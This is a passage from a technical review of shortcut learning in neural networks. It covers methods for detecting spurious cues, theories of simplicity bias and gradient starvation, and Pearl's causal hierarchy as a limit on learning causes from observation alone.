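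The maps often highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For dog photographs, the simplest mapping method scored 0.71 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 on networks that ignored it. For hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56, respectively. None of the four mapping methods reliably revealed the blur. If an engineer doesn't know about a tag and inspects only images without one, no map can reveal it.

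They also tested concept activation, which measures how much an answer changes when the network's internal state moves towards a concept the user has named. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers named them, and raised fewer false alarms than the maps, but it struggled with the blur even when they named it. A third method, which ranks training images by their influence on an answer, helped only when the user already knew to pick an image containing the cue.

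Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants saw no explanations, the median rating was 4. With any of the three kinds of explanation, it was 3, so participants were more doubtful but did not clearly reject the classifier. When the researchers warned participants about possible cues, only those who used concept activation rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

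*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and argues that some of them may reveal unknown cues after all. More recent methods try to describe the cue in words, so that nobody has to interpret a map. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five cues in training data for audio classifiers, which learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly named three of those four and described the other, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms, although five cues make a small test.

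*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for shortcuts in image models by looking for internal concepts that the model uses for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. This requires some knowledge of what unbiased data look like. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state into a few active features from a large learned set. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that these do no better than simple baselines at detecting a concept specified in advance, but argue that they are useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified, including spurious correlations.

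### Information that a model has but does not use

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal state. Researchers run examples through the model, record the numbers at one layer and train the probe on them. If it works on new examples, that layer contains information about the property.

The main weakness of probes is that they can detect information the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, a for the sentiment of a film review and b for who is speaking, and its answer depends only on a. A probe could identify the speaker perfectly from b, but changing b would never change the answer.

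In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) tries to address this by training two probes at each layer, one for the right answer and one for the cue. Each probe's weights, w_c for the answer and w_s for the cue, define a direction in the model's internal space. Entanglement is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions, |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖). In the example above, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so entanglement is 0. It would be 1 if they lay along the same line. Singh hypothesizes that a cue does the most harm when entanglement is high in the deeper layers.

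Singh trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one experiment, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Raising the share of training examples with the capitals cue from 0% to 99% cut accuracy on ordinary text from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. With the speaker cue, Gemma still scored 84.2%, even though probes could identify the speaker almost perfectly. Entanglement was lower for the speaker cue than for capitals.

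Singh then added an entanglement penalty during training. Accuracy without the cue improved for capitals and for a third cue, word overlap in textual inference, but not for the speaker cue.

These results need independent confirmation. All four reported improvements, for two models and two cues, are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence, and the charts label the curves for repeated runs "illustrative". Entanglement also does not clearly distinguish the overlap cue from the speaker cue, since the plotted values for Llama lie between roughly 0.09 and 0.15 for both. The two cues also did similar harm. In runs without the penalty, Llama scored 15.0 points lower on the balanced test than when the overlap cue was always right, and 14.0 points lower without the speaker cue than with it.

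### Changing the internal feature

Removing or altering a feature and seeing whether the answer changes is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. In the two-number example, changing a affects the answer but changing b does not, which the probes alone could not have established. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues for testing attention heads this way. These are the parts of a language model that carry information between words. Researchers at first assumed that the words a head weighted most were the ones that mattered to the answer. Later studies found that those weights were an unreliable guide, whereas switching off a head tests its effect directly.

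In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews as cues. They found attention heads that responded to the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut.

Intervention can also locate a shortcut in a model that many others depend on. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied models that learn without labels for a particular task, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and which developers use as a base for classifiers. Attribution maps suggested that CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because both photographs had a logo in the corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP was 85.0% accurate,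 but only 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every image. After they removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% on those with logos. The text features had therefore caused the drop, and the classifier did not need them for this task.

A medical version of CLIP had the same weakness. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative images (40%) from one of the two data sources. The maps again highlighted text on the X-rays.

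Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a detector of manufacturing defects that relied partly on fine pixel-level noise. When they switched to a better method of resizing images, which smoothed out the noise, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring the images before they reached the detector largely fixed the problem. The researchers attribute these failures more to the way such models learn than to flaws in the data.

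Interventions can be hard to interpret too. Switching off an attention head may have no effect because other heads often supply the same information. Removing a feature can also destroy information that the model legitimately needs, so a changed answer does not always mean that the model was using a shortcut.

### UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes a procedure that both proposes cues and checks whether a model uses them. Its causal check edits the input text without changing the model's internals, so it extends the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues to cues that no person has suggested.

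For textual inference, Ravuru and Srivastava took 5,000 training examples from MultiNLI and gave them in small batches, without the answers, to the language model GPT-4o. It proposed surface patterns and wrote each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. They then checked whether each pattern correlated with a particular answer in one part of the data and again in another. They ranked those that passed by strength, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

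A pattern in the data may not affect the model's answers, so two more checks tested whether it did. The first used examples in which the pattern pointed to the wrong answer and measured whether the model gave that answer unusually often. It did for all ten patterns. For the second, GPT-4o made small edits that removed the pattern but kept the relation between the two sentences. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B checked whether the right answer had stayed the same. A pattern counted as verified if the edits lowered the probability of its associated answer by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

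They ran these checks on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger initial training. They verified nine patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa, and the results were the same for three random seeds. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated answer with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
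|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | implied | 3.49 | 106 | verified | verified |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | verified | verified |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | open | 3.26 | 93 | verified | verified |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | verified | not verified |
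| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | verified | not verified |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | not verified | not verified |

The pattern with the strongest association in the data was the one that failed verification in both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model uses it. But the edits for this pattern lowered the probability of the associated answer by 7.4 points on average, and with only 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava also describe RoBERTa as immune to the three patterns verified only in BERT. RoBERTa's average drops were below 3 points, but these patterns had only 47 to 78 pairs each, so it may still rely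 on them weakly.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the verified patterns to retrain the models. In the most successful method for HANS, they combined the main model with a small one whose only input was which patterns were present, so the main model gained little from learning what the small one could already predict. They also gave different weights to examples with and without each pattern. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.08 points to 78.6%. BERT had started at 52.4%, close to the 50% it would get by always following word overlap. Its retrained accuracy varied considerably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

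Erasing the patterns from BERT's internal state worked much worse, lowering its MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points. In toxic comment detection, retraining only the final layer with the discovered patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to film reviews, where words such as "excellent" are legitimate evidence of sentiment. None of the 13 patterns they could test was verified. However, an edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive often substitutes another positive word, so a model that only counted positive words could also pass.

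A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the right answer. The edits can still change other things about a sentence, and they often remove several patterns at once, which may exaggerate the effect of each. UNMASK also cannot find cues that are hard to express in short code, such as topic or style.

### Combining internal and behavioural tests

Simple behavioural tests, such as withholding part of the input and scoring each data source separately, are a sensible first step because they need no access to the model's internals. Clustered attribution maps and automatically proposed patterns can then suggest further cues. Using both helps because they miss different things. Maps may not reveal a blur, and patterns written as short pieces of code cannot describe a writing style.

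The next step is to test each suspected cue by editing it into or out of real examples and, where possible, by altering the corresponding internal feature. If the model's answers change, developers can measure how much the shortcut reduces accuracy by testing the model on a large enough group of examples where the cue conflicts with the correct answer. After retraining, they should repeat the search and test the model on data from a new source, since the model may have replaced one shortcut with another.

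If no cue passes these checks and there were enough examples to detect an effect, the model probably does not rely heavily on any of the cues tested. It may still rely on a cue that the search could not represent. Ravuru and Srivastava had this problem when they searched a dataset of human preferences between AI replies. In the subset about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significantly associated with the preferred reply. They could not tell whether the subset contained no surface cues or only cues that their code could not describe.

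## The view that training favours the easiest cue

Training data usually contain several cues that correlate with the right answer, some easier for a network to learn than others. On this view, gradient descent finds the easiest cue early. This lowers the loss, and the remaining errors are too small to make the network learn anything harder. If the easy cue is incidental to the task, the network has learned a shortcut. Training on correlated data would then normally produce shortcuts unless something in the data or the method prevented them.

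### One simple cue against many complex ones

Testing this view requires a definition of "simple". Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a cue's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. For example, if a numerical cue is above 0.1 for all positive examples and below −0.1 for all negative ones, one threshold separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along a second cue, a model needs four thresholds. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but the second is more complex.

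Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple cue and 49 complex, five-band cues. To see which cues the networks used, they shuffled some cues among the examples, which broke the link between those cues and the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the complex cues had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the simple one.

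The networks relied on the simple cue alone even when other cues were better predictors. In another dataset, the simple cue could give the right answer for only 95% of examples, while each seven-band cue could give it for all of them. The networks scored about 95% on a test drawn from the same distribution, where using any seven-band cue would have scored 100%. They got between 98% and almost 100% of the training examples right, presumably by memorising the examples that the simple cue got wrong. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help.

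The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use.

A simple case shows why gradient descent learns the simple cue first. Suppose one class has the value 0 on a three-band cue, and the other has −1 or +1 equally often. The average is 0 for both classes, so at the start of training a larger weight on this cue helps about as many examples as it harms, and the gradient is close to zero. With a simple cue, every example pushes the weight in the same direction. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on these two cues plus random noise, puts a large weight on the simple cue within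 a few steps, while its weights on the three-band cue barely change from their random starting values.

### Predictivity and availability

The number of straight pieces is only one thing that makes a cue easy. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). A large background is more available than a small bird, whichever predicts the label better.

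They generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden cues. The core cue matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the shortcut cue matched the label, and made that cue more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. Some reliance on the weaker cue can be statistically justified, so they calculated how much an ideal classifier would rely on each cue and counted only reliance on the shortcut beyond that level as shortcut bias.

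When both cues were 90% predictive, the network relied more on the more available one. When the researchers made the shortcut 64 times as strong as the core cue, the network relied on it too much even though it was less predictive, at 85%. This bias toward the more available cue grew as they added layers. Networks without nonlinear units had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

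Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. According to their formula, such a network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ, where a is the cue's strength in the input and μ rises with its predictivity. Since μ is 1.28 for a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 for 85%, the network favours the 85% cue once that cue is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the 90% one. The formula is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size, because the derivation depends on several approximations and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure.

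The results also held for images. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was more predictive. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and gradually made the background more predictive. As they did so, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy rose when they enlarged the bird, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour. This is good evidence for the role of availability, because these edits changed how easily the network could extract the background without changing the background's correlation with the label.

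For a linear model with one core cue and one spurious cue, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the two properties in a single condition. Training favours the spurious cue if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core cues and α is the share of examples in which the spurious cue matches the label. The spurious cue therefore has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core cue (1/0.9) if it matches the label in 95% of examples, and more than twice as strong if it matches in 75%.

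### How an early cue starves later ones

A network that has learned an easy cue could in principle also learn a harder one, but the usual classification losses make this slow because an example affects the weights less as its margin grows. The margin, m, is positive when the network's answer is right and increases with its confidence in that answer. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), an example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and about 0.018 at m = 4.

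Suppose a cue gives the right answer for all 1,000 training examples. At the start, every margin is 0 and the examples have a combined pull of 500. Once the network has learned the cue well enough to give each example a margin of 4, the combined pull falls to 18. If the network has not learned the intended rule by then, it must learn it from updates about 28 times weaker.

The calculation changes if the cue points to the wrong answer in 50 of the 1,000 examples. When the other 950 have a margin of 4, these 50 have a margin of −4 and a pull of 0.982 each. Their combined pull is 49, against 17 for the other 950, so the network's reliance on the cue starts to shrink. The two groups balance when e^m = 950/50, at a margin of 2.94, where each group has a total pull of 47.5. The groups pull in opposite directions on the cue, but both favour the intended rule, with a combined pull of 95. That is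 about a fifth of the original 500, so the network keeps learning the intended rule, but more slowly.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and named this effect *gradient starvation*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network when two features differ in strength and learning one affects learning the other.

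It also shows the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just fit between them, the network used almost only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs did. This penalty keeps margins small, so examples continue to contribute to the updates, and one would expect that to help if starvation was the cause.

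However, large margins cannot be the whole explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained to minimise squared error. In the standard theory they use, the error along each direction in the data shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is time, η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the network responds to that direction. If λ is ten times as large for the shortcut as for the core cue, then when the shortcut's error has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the core cue's error is still at 63%. Lim and colleagues show that a shortcut has a large λ when most examples contain it.

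They also found that the shortcut can keep its greater influence after training converges, even with a penalty on large margins. In the simplest version of their formula, the network's final weight on a cluster of examples is πμ/(σ² + πμ²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ is its distance from the origin and σ² is the spread of the examples within clusters. With μ and σ² both equal to 1, a cluster with 90% of the data has a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% has a weight of 0.09. If σ² is 0.01 instead, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The imbalance matters most when examples within a cluster vary a lot. These weights describe the best linear fit to the data, so training for longer would not bring them closer together.

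### The XOR theorem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the competition between a shortcut and an intended rule throughout training. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either −1 or +1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number is informative on its own. The third number is the spurious cue, which equals the right answer except in a fraction λ of the examples, the conflicting group. The remaining numbers are noise.

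The network has two layers of weights and uses ReLU units. LaBonte and Muthukumar train it with the logistic loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a fresh batch of examples. Earlier work had proved that when there is no spurious cue, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d.

They divide training into three phases:

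- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each hidden unit has a weight on the cue and an output weight, which start with random signs. Where the signs disagree, the updates push the cue weight through zero until they agree.
- **Phase Ib** begins once the signs agree. The weights on the cue now grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal also grow in proportion to their size, but the cue gets a head start that is larger by a factor of about √d, which is 100 when d is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network's answer matches the cue on almost every input.
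- **Phase II** takes up most of training. Margins are now large and positive for the majority of examples, and about equally large and negative for the conflicting group. Growth of the cue weights slows but does not stop. Growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a factor of roughly e^−γ, where γ is the average size of the margins, so the stronger the cue becomes, the more it suppresses the signal.

The theorem applies when the number of examples would have been enough, up to small factors, to learn XOR without the cue. With high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^−C on the majority and at most d^−C on the conflicting group, where C is a constant. As d grows, these bounds tend to 1 and 0, so accuracy on the conflicting group falls below the 50% that guessing would give. BERT showed the same pattern in the test by McCoy and colleagues, where it was always wrong on sentences that swapped subject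 and object.

The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the conflicting share must approach zero as d grows. It can shrink slowly, because 1/log d only halves when d goes from 100 to 10,000. Only Phase II needs this condition. The cue's early lead also occurs when the conflicting share stays constant.

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer what they call preliminary evidence for the case where the share of conflicting examples is constant. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough share, the cue weights first grew and then shrank, and several hidden units picked up the XOR signal at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, with some units carrying the signal while others still carried the cue.

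They also derive a formula for an idealised network with a single hidden unit. Here are its predictions if the weight on the XOR signal starts at 0.01, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

| Conflicting share | Margin at which the cue stops growing | Time until the signal overtakes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 404 |

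Real networks may take longer. In one of the simulations, the cue dominated throughout the plotted run even though 10% of the examples conflicted with it. But the trend suggests that whether a shortcut lasts depends on how many exceptions the data contain and when training stops. The Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues also had far higher worst-group accuracy after full training than after a single pass through the data. Reweighting methods give the exceptions more weight, which has a similar effect to raising their share of the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the combined length of a description of the rule and the data to predict when more data will move a network from a simple cue to a complex one.

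### Equally good networks that differ

In some datasets, a shortcut improves the score even for a network that has fully learned the intended rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous, sometimes based on information that was not in the photograph, so a classifier must use the ink to get the best possible score on such data.

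In other datasets, many rules achieve the same score, which the paper calls underspecification. The paper illustrates this with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and D = 5. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 15% at the peak of the second. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

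The same ambiguity affects large networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated one.

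They also trained 100 versions of BERT to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how closely each version's association of professions with gender followed the actual share of women in those professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes considerably more than others.

The BERT models shared the same design and training data but relied on the easiest cue to different degrees. This suggests that simplicity bias is a tendency, and that chance events in training can strengthen or weaken it.

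### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the proofs concern small or idealised networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge that their proof covers only two-layer networks, inputs of −1 and +1, and a single cue competing with a single signal. Hermann and colleagues' analysis and the *Gradient Starvation* theorem both rely on an approximation for extremely wide networks whose parameters barely change during training. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations of extreme bias used partly artificial images because the separate features of a natural image are hard to identify.

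Some evidence for this view comes from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that grammatical patterns dominate their training updates and slow the learning of meaning. The proof relies on a simplified picture of the loss. It also assumes that the loss curves much more steeply along the grammatical directions, which the researchers checked by experiment. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which transformers' simplicity bias was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn from.

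The digit-and-photograph experiment may also overstate how much a network ignores. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to that task and kept only the strongest components of the trained networks, and these reduced networks responded to the photographs. A network may therefore learn something about a complex cue even when its final answers do not depend on it.

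A more basic difficulty is that "easy" can end up meaning whatever the network learned. Hermann and colleagues first inferred that backgrounds in Waterbirds are highly available from the fact that networks relied on them more than their predictivity justified. That inference alone would be circular, but editing the backgrounds made the claim testable. In their artificial data, they had set the strength of each cue before training. Human intuition about which cues are easy is a poor substitute for such measurements, as the network's use of location in the stars and moons example shows.

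### When simplicity bias helps

A bias towards simple rules is harmful only if the simplest adequate rule is a shortcut. If the strongest feature is the intended one, gradient starvation can prevent a network from learning weaker features that would lead to overfitting. The network that learned addition modulo 113 needed a penalty on large parameters to move from memorised sums to a compact rule.

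In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested what happens when the bias is weaker. Muon is a recent optimiser that is popular because it trains networks quickly, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. An ordinary update changes a layer's weights more in some directions than in others. Muon rescales the update so that its strength is about the same in every direction. For example, strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions both become 1.

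As a result, Muon learns features together, while SGD learns them one at a time, starting with the strongest. In the linear networks that Dragutinović and colleagues analyse, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a feature of strength s, while a simplified version of Muon takes time proportional to √s. A feature 100 times weaker than another therefore takes 100 times as long to learn with gradient descent, but a tenth as long with simplified Muon.

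Earlier papers had argued that an optimiser without simplicity bias should rely less on shortcuts. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. After training, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network trained with SGD followed the shape more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. They also varied the pixel's brightness during training and tested the networks on images without the pixel. SGD was more accurate when the training pixel was faint, but Muon was more accurate when it was bright enough. They attribute this to SGD concentrating on the strongest feature, which is the digit's shape when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright.

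They also found that simplicity bias can help a network discover structure that several tasks share. In one experiment, a network had to learn the same four-item mapping across seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations. When trained with SGD, it also gave the right outputs for the other 35, but when trained with a simplified version of Muon, it learned the 14 perfectly and failed on the rest. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The one trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which it hadn't been trained on, almost as well as in steps of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

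All these tasks are small, and SGD is too unstable for training very large models, so nobody has made the same comparison at that scale. The pixel experiment is also limited, whatever the optimiser, because the shape and the pixel both identified the digit in every training image. Changing the optimiser or the brightness changed which cue the network relied on, but nothing in the images indicated which one it should have used.

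## The view that observation alone cannot teach causal structure

More images of the same kind would not have shown whether the network in the pixel experiment should use the shape or the pixel. Some researchers think that learning about causes from observation usually has the same problem, because several causal explanations may fit the same data. A shortcut cue can predict something without causing it. In the hospital X-rays, metal tokens predicted pneumonia, but taping one to a healthy patient would not cause the disease.

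### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a hypothetical drug, where X = 1 means that a patient takes the drug and Y = 1 means that the patient survives.

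Association concerns what an observer sees. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the survival rate among patients who happened to take the drug. In the example it is 74%, compared with 32% among those who did not, so the drug looks helpful.

Intervention concerns what happens when someone acts. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the survival rate if an official gives everyone the drug, whatever their doctors would have chosen. That rate is 25%, compared with 40% if nobody gets the drug. The drug kills every patient without a natural resistance to the disease, but doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant people have. The treated patients did well because most of them were resistant.

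A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to particular people if something had been different. Of the patients who died without the drug, only about 2% would have survived with it. Of those who survived without it, about 89% would have died with it. So the doctors had chosen well, even though treating everyone would be a disaster. No trial can measure these figures directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Pearl explains in the note *3 layer causal hierarchy* that randomised trials can answer questions about interventions, but answering counterfactual questions requires knowing the equations that produce the outcomes, or at least some properties of those equations.

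### The smallest example

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time. Both are then 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in another 45%, and each of the two mismatches makes up 5%. At least three mechanisms produce exactly these data:

| Mechanism | Chance that Y = 1 when X happens to be 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1 |
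|---|---|---|
| X is a coin flip, and Y copies X 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y is a coin flip, and X copies Y 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden coin flip determines X, and Y copies the hidden flip 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the second and third cases, setting X does not affect Y, so Y is still 1 half the time. A million observed pairs would be enough to estimate the 0.9 in the middle column to within about 0.001, but would give no information about which row is right. Setting X to 1 in just 20 trials would usually show whether X affects Y, since Y would be 1 about 18 times if it does and about 10 times if it does not.

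A model trained to predict Y from X would score 90% in all three cases on a test drawn from the same distribution as its training data. If someone then set X at random, the model's accuracy would stay at 90% in the first case and fall to 50% in the other two, where its rule was a shortcut.

Even if the experiment shows that X causes Y, it leaves some counterfactuals open. Y might copy X except when random noise reverses it, which happens 10% of the time. Or Y might copy X in 80% of cases, always be 1 in another 10%, and always be 0 in the remaining 10%. Both mechanisms predict the same result for every experiment on X. But they differ on whether, in a case where X and Y were both 1, Y would still have been 1 if X had been 0. Under the first mechanism it never would, and under the second it would in one such case out of nine.

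### What the causal hierarchy theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such examples are typical. Their structural causal models consist of background variables with a probability distribution and a function for each observed variable that determines its value from the background variables and other observed variables. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every such model, the facts at one level do not determine all the facts at the level above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

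Observations alone never determine the effects of all interventions. For any causal model, the proof constructs another that produces the same observations but in which interventions have different effects. If the observed variables are correlated, a hidden common cause produces the correlations in the second model, and no observed variable affects any other. If they are uncorrelated, the second model adds an effect that does not show in the observations. For example, the recovery rate might be one half both among patients who took a treatment and among those who did not, even though giving it to everyone would raise the rate to three quarters. This happens if a quarter of all patients need the treatment to recover and none of them receives it.

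Measuring more variables does not necessarily help. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y, and a reversed chain that produces the same observations. If each link fails 10% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second.

The theorem assumes finitely many variables and no causal loops, but almost nothing about the mechanisms. Scientists who infer causes from observation must therefore assume more. One common assumption, faithfulness, is that causal effects do not cancel out so exactly that they don't show up in the data. For example, if X and Y are independent overall but correlated among cases with the same Z, faithfulness implies that Z causes neither of them. Scientists can often recover part of the causal structure with such assumptions, but not the direction in the two-variable example. *A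 Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result, that the causal models that allow substantive inference without assumptions form a negligible set in a topological sense.

This is a strong argument against expecting more of the same data to reveal causes. A model trained on observations may still get causes right if its inductive bias happens to favour the right explanation, but the observations cannot confirm that it has.

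### The broader claim about what learning needs

Several well-known critics of current AI argue more broadly that learning requires built-in structure, a grasp of objects or active experiment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for built-in machinery that manipulates symbols. Brenden Lake, also a cognitive scientist, has emphasised causal models and intuitive theories of physics and of other minds. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC visual puzzles around basic notions, such as objects and counting, that people acquire early in life.

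Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, bases his case on the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at the start-up AMI and considers large language models a dead end. In October 2026, LeCun said in Seoul that such models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a fully self-driving car. LeCun wants AI to learn physical laws and causal relations so that it can predict the results of its actions.

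The comparison with teenagers shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it, because a teenager has spent well over a decade watching and handling objects and may also have been born with useful expectations about them. LeCun's account of world models is more specific. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss using AI to design chemical compounds. LeCun explains that a predictive model can be used to "figure out the necessary interventions" for giving a compound a desired property, and calls this a causal world model. Such a model has to answer questions at Pearl's second level. Training on video alone would not guarantee that it can, because video is also observation. The model would need data on the results of actions, or assumptions that substitute for that data.

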